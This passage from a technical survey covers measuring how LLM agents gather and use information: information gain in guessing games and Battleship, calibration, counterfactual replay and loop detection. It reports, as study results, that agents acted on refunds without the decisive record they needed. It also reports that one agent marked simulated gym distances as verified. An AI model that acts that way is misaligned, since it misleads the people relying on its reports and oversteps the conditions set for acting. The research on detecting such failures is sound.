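The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, or predictive entropy, and the second is the noise. Suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses, and the probability of "yes" is 95% under two of them and 5% under the other two. The average is 50%, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The noise is 0.29 bits, which leaves an EIG of 0.71 bits.

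Several earlier systems assumed that each hypothesis fixes the answer. This sets the noise to zero, so a question whose answer is a coin flip under every hypothesis scores as well as one that reliably splits the hypotheses in half. Ignoring the noise doesn't save computing time, since both terms of the information gain use the same probabilities.

In theory, EIG can also be calculated as the expected fall in entropy about the target. The two forms are equivalent only if all the probabilities come from a single joint distribution, which a language model doesn't provide. Prompting it for a hypothesis and then an answer implies a different joint distribution from prompting it in the reverse order. The designer therefore has to choose whether to measure uncertainty over the answers or over the target. Choudhury and colleagues measure it over the answers, which have only a few possible values.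 A hypothesis can be any name or even a paragraph, and a model's output probabilities for long texts are a poor measure of its uncertainty. Measuring uncertainty over the target could be preferable if the target were simple and the answers were long.

Choudhury and colleagues tested these choices by changing one part of the system at a time. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-72B. Each category had 100 hidden targets, and the standard errors were up to five percentage points.

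| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things | Running time (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 95% | 84% | 62% | 2 h 29 min |
| Noise term left out | 85% | 59% | 51% | 2 h 46 min |
| Uncertainty measured over hypotheses | 68% | 34% | 39% | 41 h 14 min |
| Model picks from the candidate questions | 61% | 39% | 40% | 45 min |
| No check against earlier answers | 46% | 26% | 24% | 3 h 11 min |
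| Model reasons, then asks | 51% | 48% | 46% | 35 min |
| Model asks directly | 45% | 32% | 32% | 26 min |

The check against earlier answers made the largest difference. Without it, the rest of the method did no better than direct prompting. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the person was male and still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks as candidates. Across six models and three categories, BED-LLM's success rate averaged 37.4 percentage points higher than that of direct prompting.

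The advantage was smaller when the target was a user's taste in films. Choudhury and colleagues derived 200 user profiles from real film ratings and had a model play each user. The system asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5. The simulated users rated BED-LLM's recommendations higher than those from direct prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the user were different kinds of model. Choosing questions by predictive entropy did not improve on direct prompting.

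### Battleship and the noise ceiling

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, used programs to measure expected information gain (EIG) in a version of the game Battleship. A captain looks for four hidden ships on an 8 × 8 board and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots. A spotter, who sees the whole board, answers the questions. For comparison, 42 people played 126 games in pairs.

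About 2³⁰ boards are possible, so the system keeps a weighted sample of them. A model translates each question into a Python function, and the system runs the function on every sampled board. If p is the share of the weight for which the function returns "yes", and ε is the probability that the spotter's answer is wrong, then

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no result with the given probability. Grand and colleagues set ε to 0.1. A question that divides the weight evenly then has an EIG of 0.531 bits, which is the noise ceiling, and matches the value for the even split with 10% errors. A question to which one eighth of the weight says "yes" has an EIG of 0.25 bits.

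The captains first asked their own questions. Then the system sampled up to ten questions from the model each time and asked the one with the highest expected information gain (EIG). The targeting score, which has a maximum of 1, combines how many shots hit with how many ship tiles the captain found.

| Captain | Mean EIG (bits) | Questions with zero EIG | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
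| Llama-4-Scout, selected questions | 0.469 | 0.2% | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, selected questions | 0.476 | 1.2% | 0.471 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| GPT-5, selected questions | 0.499 | 0% | 0.698 |
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 |

Llama-4-Scout gained the most from selection, at 0.227 bits per question. GPT-5 came closest to the ceiling, reaching 94% of it, and was already close without selection. Explicit EIG calculations may therefore add less to strong reasoning models than they added to the 2024 models in the BED-LLM experiments.

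Nearly doubling the information in Llama-4-Scout's questions barely improved its shooting. When the system also used the sampled boards to pick each shot, the score rose to 0.741 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.753 for GPT-4o. The answers had narrowed down the sampled boards, but a model choosing its own shots could not use those boards.

### Whose belief is it?

In Battleship, the bits describe a belief that the evaluator maintains, which may be quite different from the agent's own. The city game is a starker example. Pedrozo and colleagues played 120 games with each model, three per city, with a limit of 30 turns per game. In one condition the model saw the remaining cities at every turn, and in the other it saw only the conversation.

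| Model | Sees the remaining cities | Reasoning | Games won | Total gain (bits, maximum 5.32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | No | 8% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | Yes | 94% | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | No | 77% | 4.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Yes | 100% | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | No | 10% | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | Yes | 93% | 5.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | No | 100% | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | Yes | 100% | 5.32 |

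When Qwen3-8B played without reasoning and couldn't see the list, its questions removed an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits of uncertainty. That leaves less uncertainty than a choice between two equally likely cities, yet the model won only 8% of its games. The answers were enough for the evaluator to narrow the list to a few cities, but the model usually failed to identify the right city from them. Reasoning helped most when the model had to keep track of the possibilities itself, but it isn't always necessary, since Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of games under the same conditions without it.

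Pedrozo and colleagues also examined the questions that the reasoning models had considered and rejected. When Qwen3-8B couldn't see the list, it considered 9.7 questions per turn and 19% of the time picked the best one, meaning the one with the largest gain given the true city. When the larger model could see the list, the best question it considered gained 1.40 bits on average, although no yes-or-no question can have an EIG above 1 bit. The models therefore score worse on this comparison for passing up lucky guesses.

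An evaluator can ask an agent for its beliefs, but the agent may not act on the probabilities it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) presents a test for this. If an agent's stated probability fully captures the belief behind its choice, then among cases with the same stated probability, the choice should carry no further information about the truth. Suppose an agent calls each of 100 patches 70% likely to be safe and deploys half of them. If the deployed patches are safe far more often than the others, the agent acted on information that its stated 70% left out. An EIG calculated from the stated probabilities would then be a wrong estimate of how informative the agent's probes are.

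An evaluation can also use both the evaluator's and the agent's beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares a model's belief with the one that Bayes' rule gives for the same evidence, which isolates errors in updating. It also compares the model with an ideal Bayesian agent that chooses its own experiments, and the gap between them shows the combined effect of poor updating and poor choices of experiment.

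### When the true answer is missing

Information gain can be high even if the truth is not among the hypotheses, as when the bug is in a configuration file that the agent never considered. BED-LLM samples new hypotheses at every turn, which gives a missing answer more chances to appear than a fixed list would. In the city game, the gain depends only on how many cities remain, so if the model that prunes the list wrongly removes the target, the removal still increases the gain.

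Strict filtering can also remove the true hypothesis because of a wrong answer. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the true hypothesis has only a 35% chance of agreeing with all ten answers. Resampling doesn't bring it back, because it fails the same check again. The Battleship system instead lowers the weight of a board that contradicts an answer by a factor of nine relative to one that agrees, and later answers can restore its weight.

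One safeguard is to reserve some probability for "none of these". Suppose the agent gives each of the eight modules 10% and leaves 20% for a cause outside them. If a reliable test of modules 1 to 4 passes, the probability of an outside cause rises to 33%. If a test of modules 5 to 8 passes too, the agent knows to look outside the modules. Without the reserved 20%, it would have no hypothesis left.

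An evaluator can see when the hypotheses run out, but dropping those cases can bias the average EIG. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), agents propose examples to discover a hidden rule, and the evaluators compute EIG over the 20 most probable rules that fit the examples so far. The agents' examples had a lower average EIG than random ones. This average excludes the cases where the hypothesis set failed, meaning that the search found fewer than two fitting rules.

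### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose an agent believes that a test between two equally likely hypotheses is 90% accurate, but it is actually 60% accurate. The agent expects 0.53 bits from the test, but the true EIG is 0.03 bits. It would prefer this test to one that it correctly believes is 80% accurate, which provides 0.28 bits. Such errors can reverse the ranking of tests when they differ from test to test, though they may leave it intact when they affect all tests alike.

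Language models can supply good probabilities for some parts of the calculation but not others. Filbry and colleagues tested them on 20 Questions and on ProteinWorld, an invented laboratory where the experimenters set the probabilities, so there is a correct Bayesian answer. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct beliefs exactly in the simpler version, and with code execution they came close even where there was no exact formula. Filbry and colleagues suggest that systems that force a model to update correctly may no longer be necessary.

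In real research, the probabilities are rarely given. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 published results from cancer-cell experiments, gene screens or human genetics and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Half of the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively, but their probabilities scored no better, within the margin of error, than answering 50% every time. The models tended to give probabilities that were too low and to change them too much in response to new results. A model that applies Bayes' rule well may therefore still give a real experiment too much or too little weight.

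Better calibration improved the choice of experiments. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to give accurate probabilities and then used those probabilities to estimate expected information gain (EIG). Experiments chosen this way provided about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as those chosen by prompting the best frontier model.

The training carried over only partly to new fields. A version of the model trained on two of the three fields still gave reasonably calibrated probabilities in the third, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) similarly reports that the skill a language model learned from an explicit Bayesian agent did not transfer to a task left out of training. An evaluator should therefore check a belief model against known outcomes in the field where it will be used.

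### When the task is open-ended

In research or debugging, a probe often suggests an explanation that nobody had listed. Suppose an agent considers four equally likely causes of a crash, and a log file reveals four more that are just as plausible. The entropy rises from 2 bits to 3, a realised gain of −1 bit, even though the agent now understands the problem better. If the list keeps changing, the gains no longer add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy. The evaluator can rescore the whole trajectory with one list of every cause that came up, but this credits the agent with hypotheses it didn't yet have.

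A well-chosen target reduces this difficulty. Two programs can have different code and behave identically, so an agent that is uncertain between them may have no useful questions left to ask. Choudhury and colleagues therefore suggest defining the target as the code's output. In debugging, the target could be the part of the code that needs to change, which has fewer possible values than the full explanation of the fault.

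*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) estimates information gain without a list of possible answers. One model has up to 50 turns to identify a physical object and can ask any kind of question, such as "What is it made of?" After each answer, a separate "interpreter" model scores how strongly the answer supports concepts such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". The system raises or lowers each concept's weight accordingly, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and records the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old ones as the information gain.

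Hutson and colleagues played 858 games in each condition, one per object. A one-standard-deviation increase in this gain was associated with a 43% shorter expected game. For a simpler measure, which removes objects from a public database of common-sense facts, the figure was 19%. Gain was also useful for improving prompts. It fell when Llama-3.3-70B asked several questions of the same type in a row, and forbidding this raised the model's success rate from 39.4% to 80.0%. Requiring open-ended questions, which had scored higher than yes-or-no questions, raised it to 97.4%.

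The 43% figure is a correlation, and part of it could come from how the measure works. The belief starts empty, so early answers introduce many new concepts and produce large gains. Short games consist mostly of early turns, so they would have a higher average gain even if their questions were no better. The success rates under the new prompts are stronger evidence, because Hutson and colleagues changed the questions and measured the outcome directly.

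### Absolute values and rankings

The bit values in GuessingGame can help compare questions, but only within the same set-up, and they don't measure how much uncertainty about the object has been removed. Concepts such as "metal" and "sharp" compete for the same total weight, even though both can be true of an object. The formula also divides by a concept's previous weight, which is zero for a new concept, so it substitutes 10⁻¹². A new concept that takes 10% of the weight then adds 3.7 bits, but it would add 1.7 bits if the substitute were 10⁻⁶.

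BED-LLM's estimates are also safer to use for ranking questions than as measurements in bits. Fifteen equally weighted hypotheses have an entropy of 3.9 bits however many animals are possible, so the system can't tell how far it is from the answer. But it needs only the order of the questions to choose one. Choudhury and colleagues followed five candidate questions in one game and found that they ranked the same with 10 hypotheses as with 85, although the estimates were still changing. A single game is weak evidence, but the finding fits the results of Kobalczyk and colleagues with 20 animals. An evaluator who adds up bits over a trajectory, or uses them as a training reward as in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), relies on the values as well as the order.

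An information-gain estimate can be trusted as an absolute number when the evaluator knows every possibility, has a justified starting belief about them and can determine which ones each answer rules out. The city game meets these conditions as long as the model that prunes the list makes no mistakes. Battleship comes close, because the rules define the possible boards and programs evaluate the questions. But a question can be mistranslated into a program. One program that Grand and colleagues print checks column 5, although the question was about row E.

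The Battleship values also depend on the assumed error rate. GPT-5, which played the spotter, answered 94% of people's questions correctly in a separate test. Assuming a 6% error rate would raise the maximum from 0.531 to 0.67 bits. The ranking of questions would stay the same, because at any fixed error rate below 50%, the best question is the one that divides the weight most evenly.

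## Did the agent use what it found?

An agent can obtain the right information and then fail to act on it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using a chemistry simulator whose reports were up to 847,000 characters long. In one condition the agents received the report cut to a fixed length, and in the other they received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. They computed the correct value about as often in both conditions, but gave it as their answer less often when they had to look it up.

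Information gain can't detect when an agent ignores what it found. The agent's own account is also unreliable, because the agent may cite a result that had no effect on its answer or omit one that did. Counterfactual replay directly tests whether the agent used an observation. An evaluator removes or alters the observation, reruns or rescores the rest of the trajectory, and checks what changes.

### What to change and what to hold fixed

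| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | One document disappears from the results | All earlier steps and the other documents | A new run of the remaining steps for every document |
| Mask | A notice such as "access restricted" replaces the result | All earlier steps and the agent's request | A new run, in which the agent may react to the notice |
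| Swap | An unrelated result of the same kind replaces the real one | The request and the format of the result | An extra scoring pass or a new run |
| Contradict | One field takes a value that should alter the decision | The task, the tools and the other records | Writing a variant with a known right response |
| Resample | The agent chooses one action again | All earlier steps and the model | Many runs, because each gives only one random draw |

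Evaluators can run a trajectory again or only score it again. In a new run, the agent chooses all its later actions again, so the comparison includes effects that arise through later searches. When evaluators only rescore, they keep the text fixed and measure the probability the model now assigns to the correct answer. This takes much less compute, but it misses any effect that appears only after another search.

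### Unfamiliar input and chance variation

If an evaluator deletes a search result entirely, the model's input contains a search with nothing after it, which may have been rare in training. The answer could then change mostly because the input is unusual, rather than because information is missing. For this reason, Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, resamples steps instead of removing them. Deleting one document out of ten is less disruptive, because the model still receives an ordinary list of nine.

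Replacing what the agent found with other material of the same kind keeps the input looking normal. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) replaces retrieved documents with documents from other questions, because an empty space would differ from the real results in length and structure as well as content. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) replaces a zoomed-in piece of an image with a piece of the same shape from elsewhere in that image, rather than with a blank or random noise.

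Agents also vary between identical runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents produced between 2.0 and 4.2 different action sequences in ten identical runs. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable next word, does not remove all the variation. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts, because the load on the server slightly altered the calculations. An evaluator therefore needs unaltered replays as a control. If 10% of unaltered replays change the answer and 12% of altered ones do, the observation accounts for about two of those 12 percentage points.

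### Documents that matter for the next search

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) uses deletion to test the common assumption that a document found by search is useful if it helps someone answer the question. In one example, an agent has to name the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returns a passage that identifies Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but doesn't mention her party. The passage doesn't help a reader who has only that passage and the question, but the agent uses Lingle's name in its next query and finds the answer.

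The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that usually need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It could search up to four times and read up to ten paragraphs after each search. For every document the agent read, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted it, kept the earlier steps and reran the rest. Excluding runs that ended after one turn, they collected 23,322 observations, or more than 20 partial replays per question. They consider the method far too compute-intensive to use inside a training loop.

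They compared each replay with the original run on three measures:

- **Answer:** how far the answer's score fell, based on its overlap with the correct answer.
- **Next query:** how much worse the next search was at finding the relevant documents.
- **Effort:** how many more turns the agent needed.

They rescaled each difference to run from 0 to 1 and added the three together. The raw differences ranged from −1 to 1 for the answer and the next query, and from −2 to 3 for effort. A document whose deletion changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4, or 1.4, and a higher score means the document helped. For the static measure, they had a model with no history try to answer the question using only that document, then subtracted the model's score with no document.

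The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The table shows how the documents divided.

| | Deletion hurt the run | Deletion did not hurt the run |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a reader on its own | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Did not help a reader on its own | 35.7% | 61.0% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the 35.7% "bridge" documents, but caution that this figure largely restates the lack of correlation. Only 3.3% of documents helped the reader on their own, and deleting a document hurt the run in 36.8% of cases, so 35.6% of documents would fall in the bridge group even if the two measures were independent. The reader was also so weak that a low static score often meant the reader had failed both with and without the document. When they replaced the reader with the search engine's relevance scores, the bridge group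 was still 27.2% and the correlation was still close to zero, although this check left out the 59% of observations on which two relevance scores disagreed.

The bridge group also includes documents that may not have redirected the search as the Lingle passage did. A document can qualify because deleting it made the agent take one extra turn, even if the deletion slightly improved the answer. Names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the next query about four times as often as names found only in irrelevant documents (6.1% against 1.5%). But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues could not show that the names the agent carried into its next query came from bridge documents in particular.

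Chance could also explain part of the group. Deleting even an irrelevant paragraph changes the model's input, which may lead the agent to act differently and happen to reach a worse answer. On average, deletion left the answer score 0.02 higher, so harmful and helpful changes roughly cancelled out. The experiment had no control for such accidental changes. It also covered only one 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger agent might need different documents or recover more easily when one is missing.

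### Comparing real results with random ones

Liang and colleagues measure how much a search raises the model's confidence in the correct answer a*:

Gain = log p(a* | real documents) − average of log p(a* | random documents)

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% after reading the real documents and 10% after reading any of the random ones, the gain is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. For longer answers, Liang and colleagues divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Computing the measure doesn't require the model to write any new text, and using it as a training reward lengthened each training step by only about 6.4%.

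This quantity differs from the information gain of the earlier sections, as Liang and colleagues point out. It depends only on the probability of the right answer, regardless of how the remaining probability is spread. The earlier test that moved a belief from 90/10 to 50/50 had a negative realised information gain, but a measure based on the right answer would give it 2.3 bits, because the probability of that answer rose fivefold, from 10% to 50%.

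The evaluator must know the right answer to calculate the gain, so the measure can't be used for open questions. If the model already knows the answer, even a well-chosen search has a gain near zero, and real documents can lower the model's confidence slightly by introducing competing facts. Liang and colleagues therefore ignore small values. The measure may also undervalue a passage like the one about Linda Lingle, which might not make the right party more probable until the agent searches again.

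Wang, Peng and colleagues tested six open models that can zoom in on parts of an image, using both re-running and re-scoring. The table gives results for three of them on V*, one of five benchmarks of fine visual detail. The last two columns show how much one zoom increased the model's margin, which is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy without zooming | Accuracy with real zooms | Accuracy with random zooms | Margin gain, real zoom | Margin gain, random zoom |
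|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0.412 | 0.359 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 0.113 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 0.200 | 0.001 |

With DeepEyes, an irrelevant piece of the image raised the model's confidence in the correct answer 87% as much as the real one did. Most of the gain came from zooming at all, whatever the model saw. Wang, Peng and colleagues subtract the irrelevant piece's gain from the real one's to get the "visual evidence gain", which averaged 0.05 for DeepEyes and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

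Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B did far worse with random zooms than with no zooming, so the loss of useful evidence can't explain the whole drop. The models often detected that the image didn't match their request and tried again, and 85% of Mini-o3's runs reached the limit on tool calls. Accuracy remained well below normal even when Wang, Peng and colleagues forced an answer at the limit. The fall in accuracy from 87.8% to 23.6% therefore reflects both lost evidence and the model's reaction to mismatched images, so it overstates how much the real zooms contributed.

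Wang, Peng and colleagues labelled a run "calling without looking" if the margin already exceeded 0.95 before the first zoom, or if no zoom had a visual evidence gain of at least 0.01. The label applied to 73% of DeepEyes runs, 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B runs and 35% of Mini-o3 runs, including any in which every zoom moved the model away from the correct answer. In the 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B runs that used zooming well by these criteria, the tool added 7.6 points to overall accuracy, but the total improvement was 6.9 points, so the other runs added nothing on balance. These results cover only zooming, and calculating the gain for each zoom requires the model's probabilities, which closed models don't expose.

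### Records that are missing or contradictory

A replay is easier to interpret when the evaluator knows how the agent should respond. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent must establish certain facts before acting. In 43 cases, they made one decisive record unavailable. For 22 of these cases, they also prepared a version in which a field in the record violated a condition for acting. The instructions and tools stayed the same, and the agent should not have acted in either version.

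When the record was contradicted, the share of runs in which the agent acted fell by 55 to 70 percentage points, depending on the model. When the record was withheld, that share fell by only 37 to 45 points, and the agents still acted in about half of the runs.

| Model | Queries to the affected tool, record available | Queries, record withheld | Acted without the record | Acted when the requester vouched for the record |
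|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.12 | 2.57 | 23 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.14 | 1.74 | 20 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1.30 | 2.26 | 23 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

The agents queried the affected tool more often when the record was missing, and 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action included at least one query to it. This doesn't prove that the agents knew the record was missing, because the count doesn't show which record they requested or whether they requested it before acting.

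In another version, the person making the request said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, which made the agents much less likely to act. Lin and colleagues conclude that a claim that contradicted the available records affected the agents more than missing evidence did. The researchers also added irrelevant records to a package of evidence that left out the decisive one. The agents then made about one more information call per run, but how often they acted did not clearly change.

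Agents that make similar numbers of queries can still differ in how they use the results. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026), six models investigated altered patient records through a tool that returned one section at a time. All six made between 7.0 and 8.3 calls per case and retrieved the same information. The best model scored 0.273 on responding to the alteration, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.050.

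### When another copy hides the effect

If an agent reads two documents that both contain the answer, deleting either one changes nothing, so both appear unused. Deleting both would leave the agent without the answer. The same information may also come from the agent's earlier reading or from the model's training. In the Hawaii example, the agent reads early on that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962. A later passage about her party is accurate and relevant, but deleting it has no effect.

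*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measures this for long documents by masking one copy of a fact and then all of them. Its "redundancy effect" is the share of correct answers that stay correct when one copy is masked but not when all are. Common benchmarks may hide this effect. For example, one benchmark's filter for ambiguous cases kept 68% of questions whose supporting fact appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose fact was repeated.

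Redundancy complicates a masking experiment in *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027). In the benchmark, agents look for the cause of a fault in a database pipeline, such as a table that supplies the previous day's exchange rates. A correct diagnosis counts as "grounded" if the agent opened at least half of the items on a reference path between the cause and the visible symptom. Seven models gave 431 correct diagnoses in 896 runs, 75 of which were not grounded.

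An agent can open an item without relying on it, so Kwok and colleagues ran a pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 55 tasks. Whenever the agent first opened an item on the reference path, they replaced its contents with a notice of restricted access. The diagnosis changed in only 2 of the 17 cases that had been correct and grounded, and in none of the 3 that had been correct but not grounded.

The agent may have had the same information from another source, or it may not have needed the masked items. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations. It had no repeated runs without masking, so even the two changes could be due to chance. With only 17 cases, the 95% interval for the rate of change runs from about 1% to 36%.

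Other tests in *DataTrace* show how a second source could let an agent answer correctly without the first. In some tasks, the error message at the start names the faulty column. When Kwok and colleagues withheld the build log but kept this message, GPT-5's accuracy only fell from 43% to 42%. When they also made the message vague, in a test with GPT-5-mini, accuracy fell from 35% to 10%. The models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an evaluator who removed only the log might wrongly conclude that its contents didn't matter.

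One remedy is to test combinations of observations. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average amount an observation adds, taken over every order in which the observations could arrive. If either of two copies is enough for success, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.5 but a deletion score of 0. Two clues that work only together, like the exclusive-or settings, also have Shapley values of 0.5 each, but each has a deletion score of 1. Comparing the two scores distinguishes duplicates from clues that depend on each other.

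*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that calculating exact Shapley values is feasible only for small numbers of documents. Ten documents already have 1,024 possible combinations. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates Shapley values for the steps of an agent's run from a random sample of combinations, within a fixed budget.

### Letting the agent choose again

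In resampling, the evaluator returns to one step, lets the agent choose again and lets the run continue. This keeps the input natural because every action comes from the agent. If the outcomes differ from the original, the choice at that step may have mattered. But the later steps also involve chance, which can make a useless step look important.

Mahale demonstrates this with a chain of four steps. Step 2 retrieves 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 acts on that value, copying it 90% of the time and reversing it 10%. The outcome is the average of the values in steps 2 and 4. Steps 1 and 3 have no influence on anything. Suppose steps 2 and 4 both had the value 1 in the original run, so the outcome was 1.

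Resampling step 1 and letting the run continue lowers the expected outcome to 0.5, because step 2 also draws a new value. Resampling step 2 also lowers it to 0.5, so the idle step 1 and the decisive retrieval in step 2 appear to have the same effect. Mahale fixes this by reusing the original run's random draws for all later steps. Step 1 then has an effect of zero, and step 2 keeps its effect of −0.5.

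An effect of zero still doesn't prove that a step was a dead step, one whose output influences nothing the agent does later. In the 10% of runs where step 4 reverses the retrieved value, a change in step 2 raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other half by the same amount, so the total effect is zero even though the retrieval influenced both halves. Resampling also gives an effect of zero when the agent makes the same choice every time, even if that choice is a crucial search, because the step never changes.

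The attribution method can also determine which step gets the credit. *Causal Agent Replay* looks for the last step with a detectable effect, where the outcome became settled. When Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the chain, it picked the action in step 4 every time. The step with the largest effect under shared random draws was the retrieval in 52 of the 60 runs. Someone evaluating information-gathering would usually want to credit the retrieval, since the final action only carried out what the retrieval had determined.

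*CausalFlow* (2026) starts from a failed run and replaces one step with a correction written by a language model. If the rest of the run then succeeds, the method attributes the failure to the original step. It tries several corrections and needs only one to work, so more attempts also raise the chance of a lucky success.

### Contradictions that agents ignore

Existing records of failed runs can show how often agents had the evidence they needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failures from six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed.

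The agents did not act on the contradiction in 60 of those 68 runs, or 88%. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify distances to nearby gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged an error in 29 of the 95 runs, and some response followed in 34, but no response completely removed the mistake. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form.

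These percentages describe only failed runs. An agent that notices a contradiction and corrects itself is more likely to succeed, and its run would be missing from the sample, so the 88% is not an estimate of how often agents ignore contradicting evidence in general. A language model did the annotation, and Wang, Wen and colleagues did not check its agreement with human annotators. But for some runs they could compare its judgment of where each error began with an existing human label, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs. The labels are defined slightly differently, so they would not always match even if both were correct.

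### A changed answer can be a worse one

Replay can show that an observation influenced an agent without showing that it helped. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive reliable tool results, misleading results or no evidence about the task. Reliable results improved performance, but agents also used persistently misleading ones, which could leave them worse off than having no evidence.

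A strong response to altered evidence can also mean that the agent follows its tools' output without judging it. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gives agents access to a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from data about linked items. The agents followed the network's output when they should have weighed it against other evidence, and more capable models deferred more. In a replay test, these agents would appear to use their observations very well, because changing the network's output would change their answers.

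An evaluator can separate influence from benefit by recording the direction of each change. Suppose that removing an observation changes the answer in 30 of 100 tasks, 15 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The observation influenced 30% of the answers but did not improve accuracy. Both directions appeared in the zooming experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B. The average visual evidence gain was +0.28 in runs that ended with a correct answer and −0.20 in runs that ended with a wrong one, so real images pushed the model away from the correct answer in many of its failures.

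Removing a result that confirms the agent's plan may rightly leave its behavior unchanged. To find out whether an agent takes a patch's test result into account, for example, the evaluator has to replace a pass with a failure and see whether the agent still deploys the patch.

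## How are repeated and circular actions detected?

Counterfactual replay takes many extra runs and happens after the fact, so it can't stop an agent from wasting calls. Repetition is easier to catch because it shows in the trajectory while the agent is still working. An agent is in a loop when it repeats an earlier action and gets the same observation, or cycles through several such actions. Detectors range from simple step counts to language models that compare the purposes of different steps. They differ in which useful repeats they flag and which useless ones they miss.

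### From counting steps to comparing results

The simplest safeguard is a step cap, which ends a run after a fixed number of actions. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses an open model to run a 16-stage genetics pipeline and allows it 200 tool calls per stage. A cap limits how long a loop can run, but reaching it doesn't show whether the agent was looping or working on a long task. In 16 runs of the pipeline, the model used up its 200 calls six times on stages whose output files were already complete.

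Counting identical calls is a more specific way to detect repetition. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that turns the tool name and arguments of each call into a short fingerprint, or hash, and keeps the 20 most recent ones. When a fingerprint appears for the third time, OpenDev skips the call and warns the model. If the model makes the same call again, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to allow it, because the model can ignore warnings. Bui added the check because agents repeatedly called a tool with the same arguments, for example to read a file that didn't exist, and the existing limits on steps and consecutive reads took effect too late.

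OpenDev's check runs before the tool does, so it can't detect whether the result has changed. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, also compares results. According to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), its check for stuck agents is triggered by four consecutive steps with identical actions and identical results. *DeLoop*'s own detector is more sensitive and flags any step whose call and observation both match those of an earlier step in the run. It ignores differences in spacing and argument order in the call, but the observations must match byte for byte.

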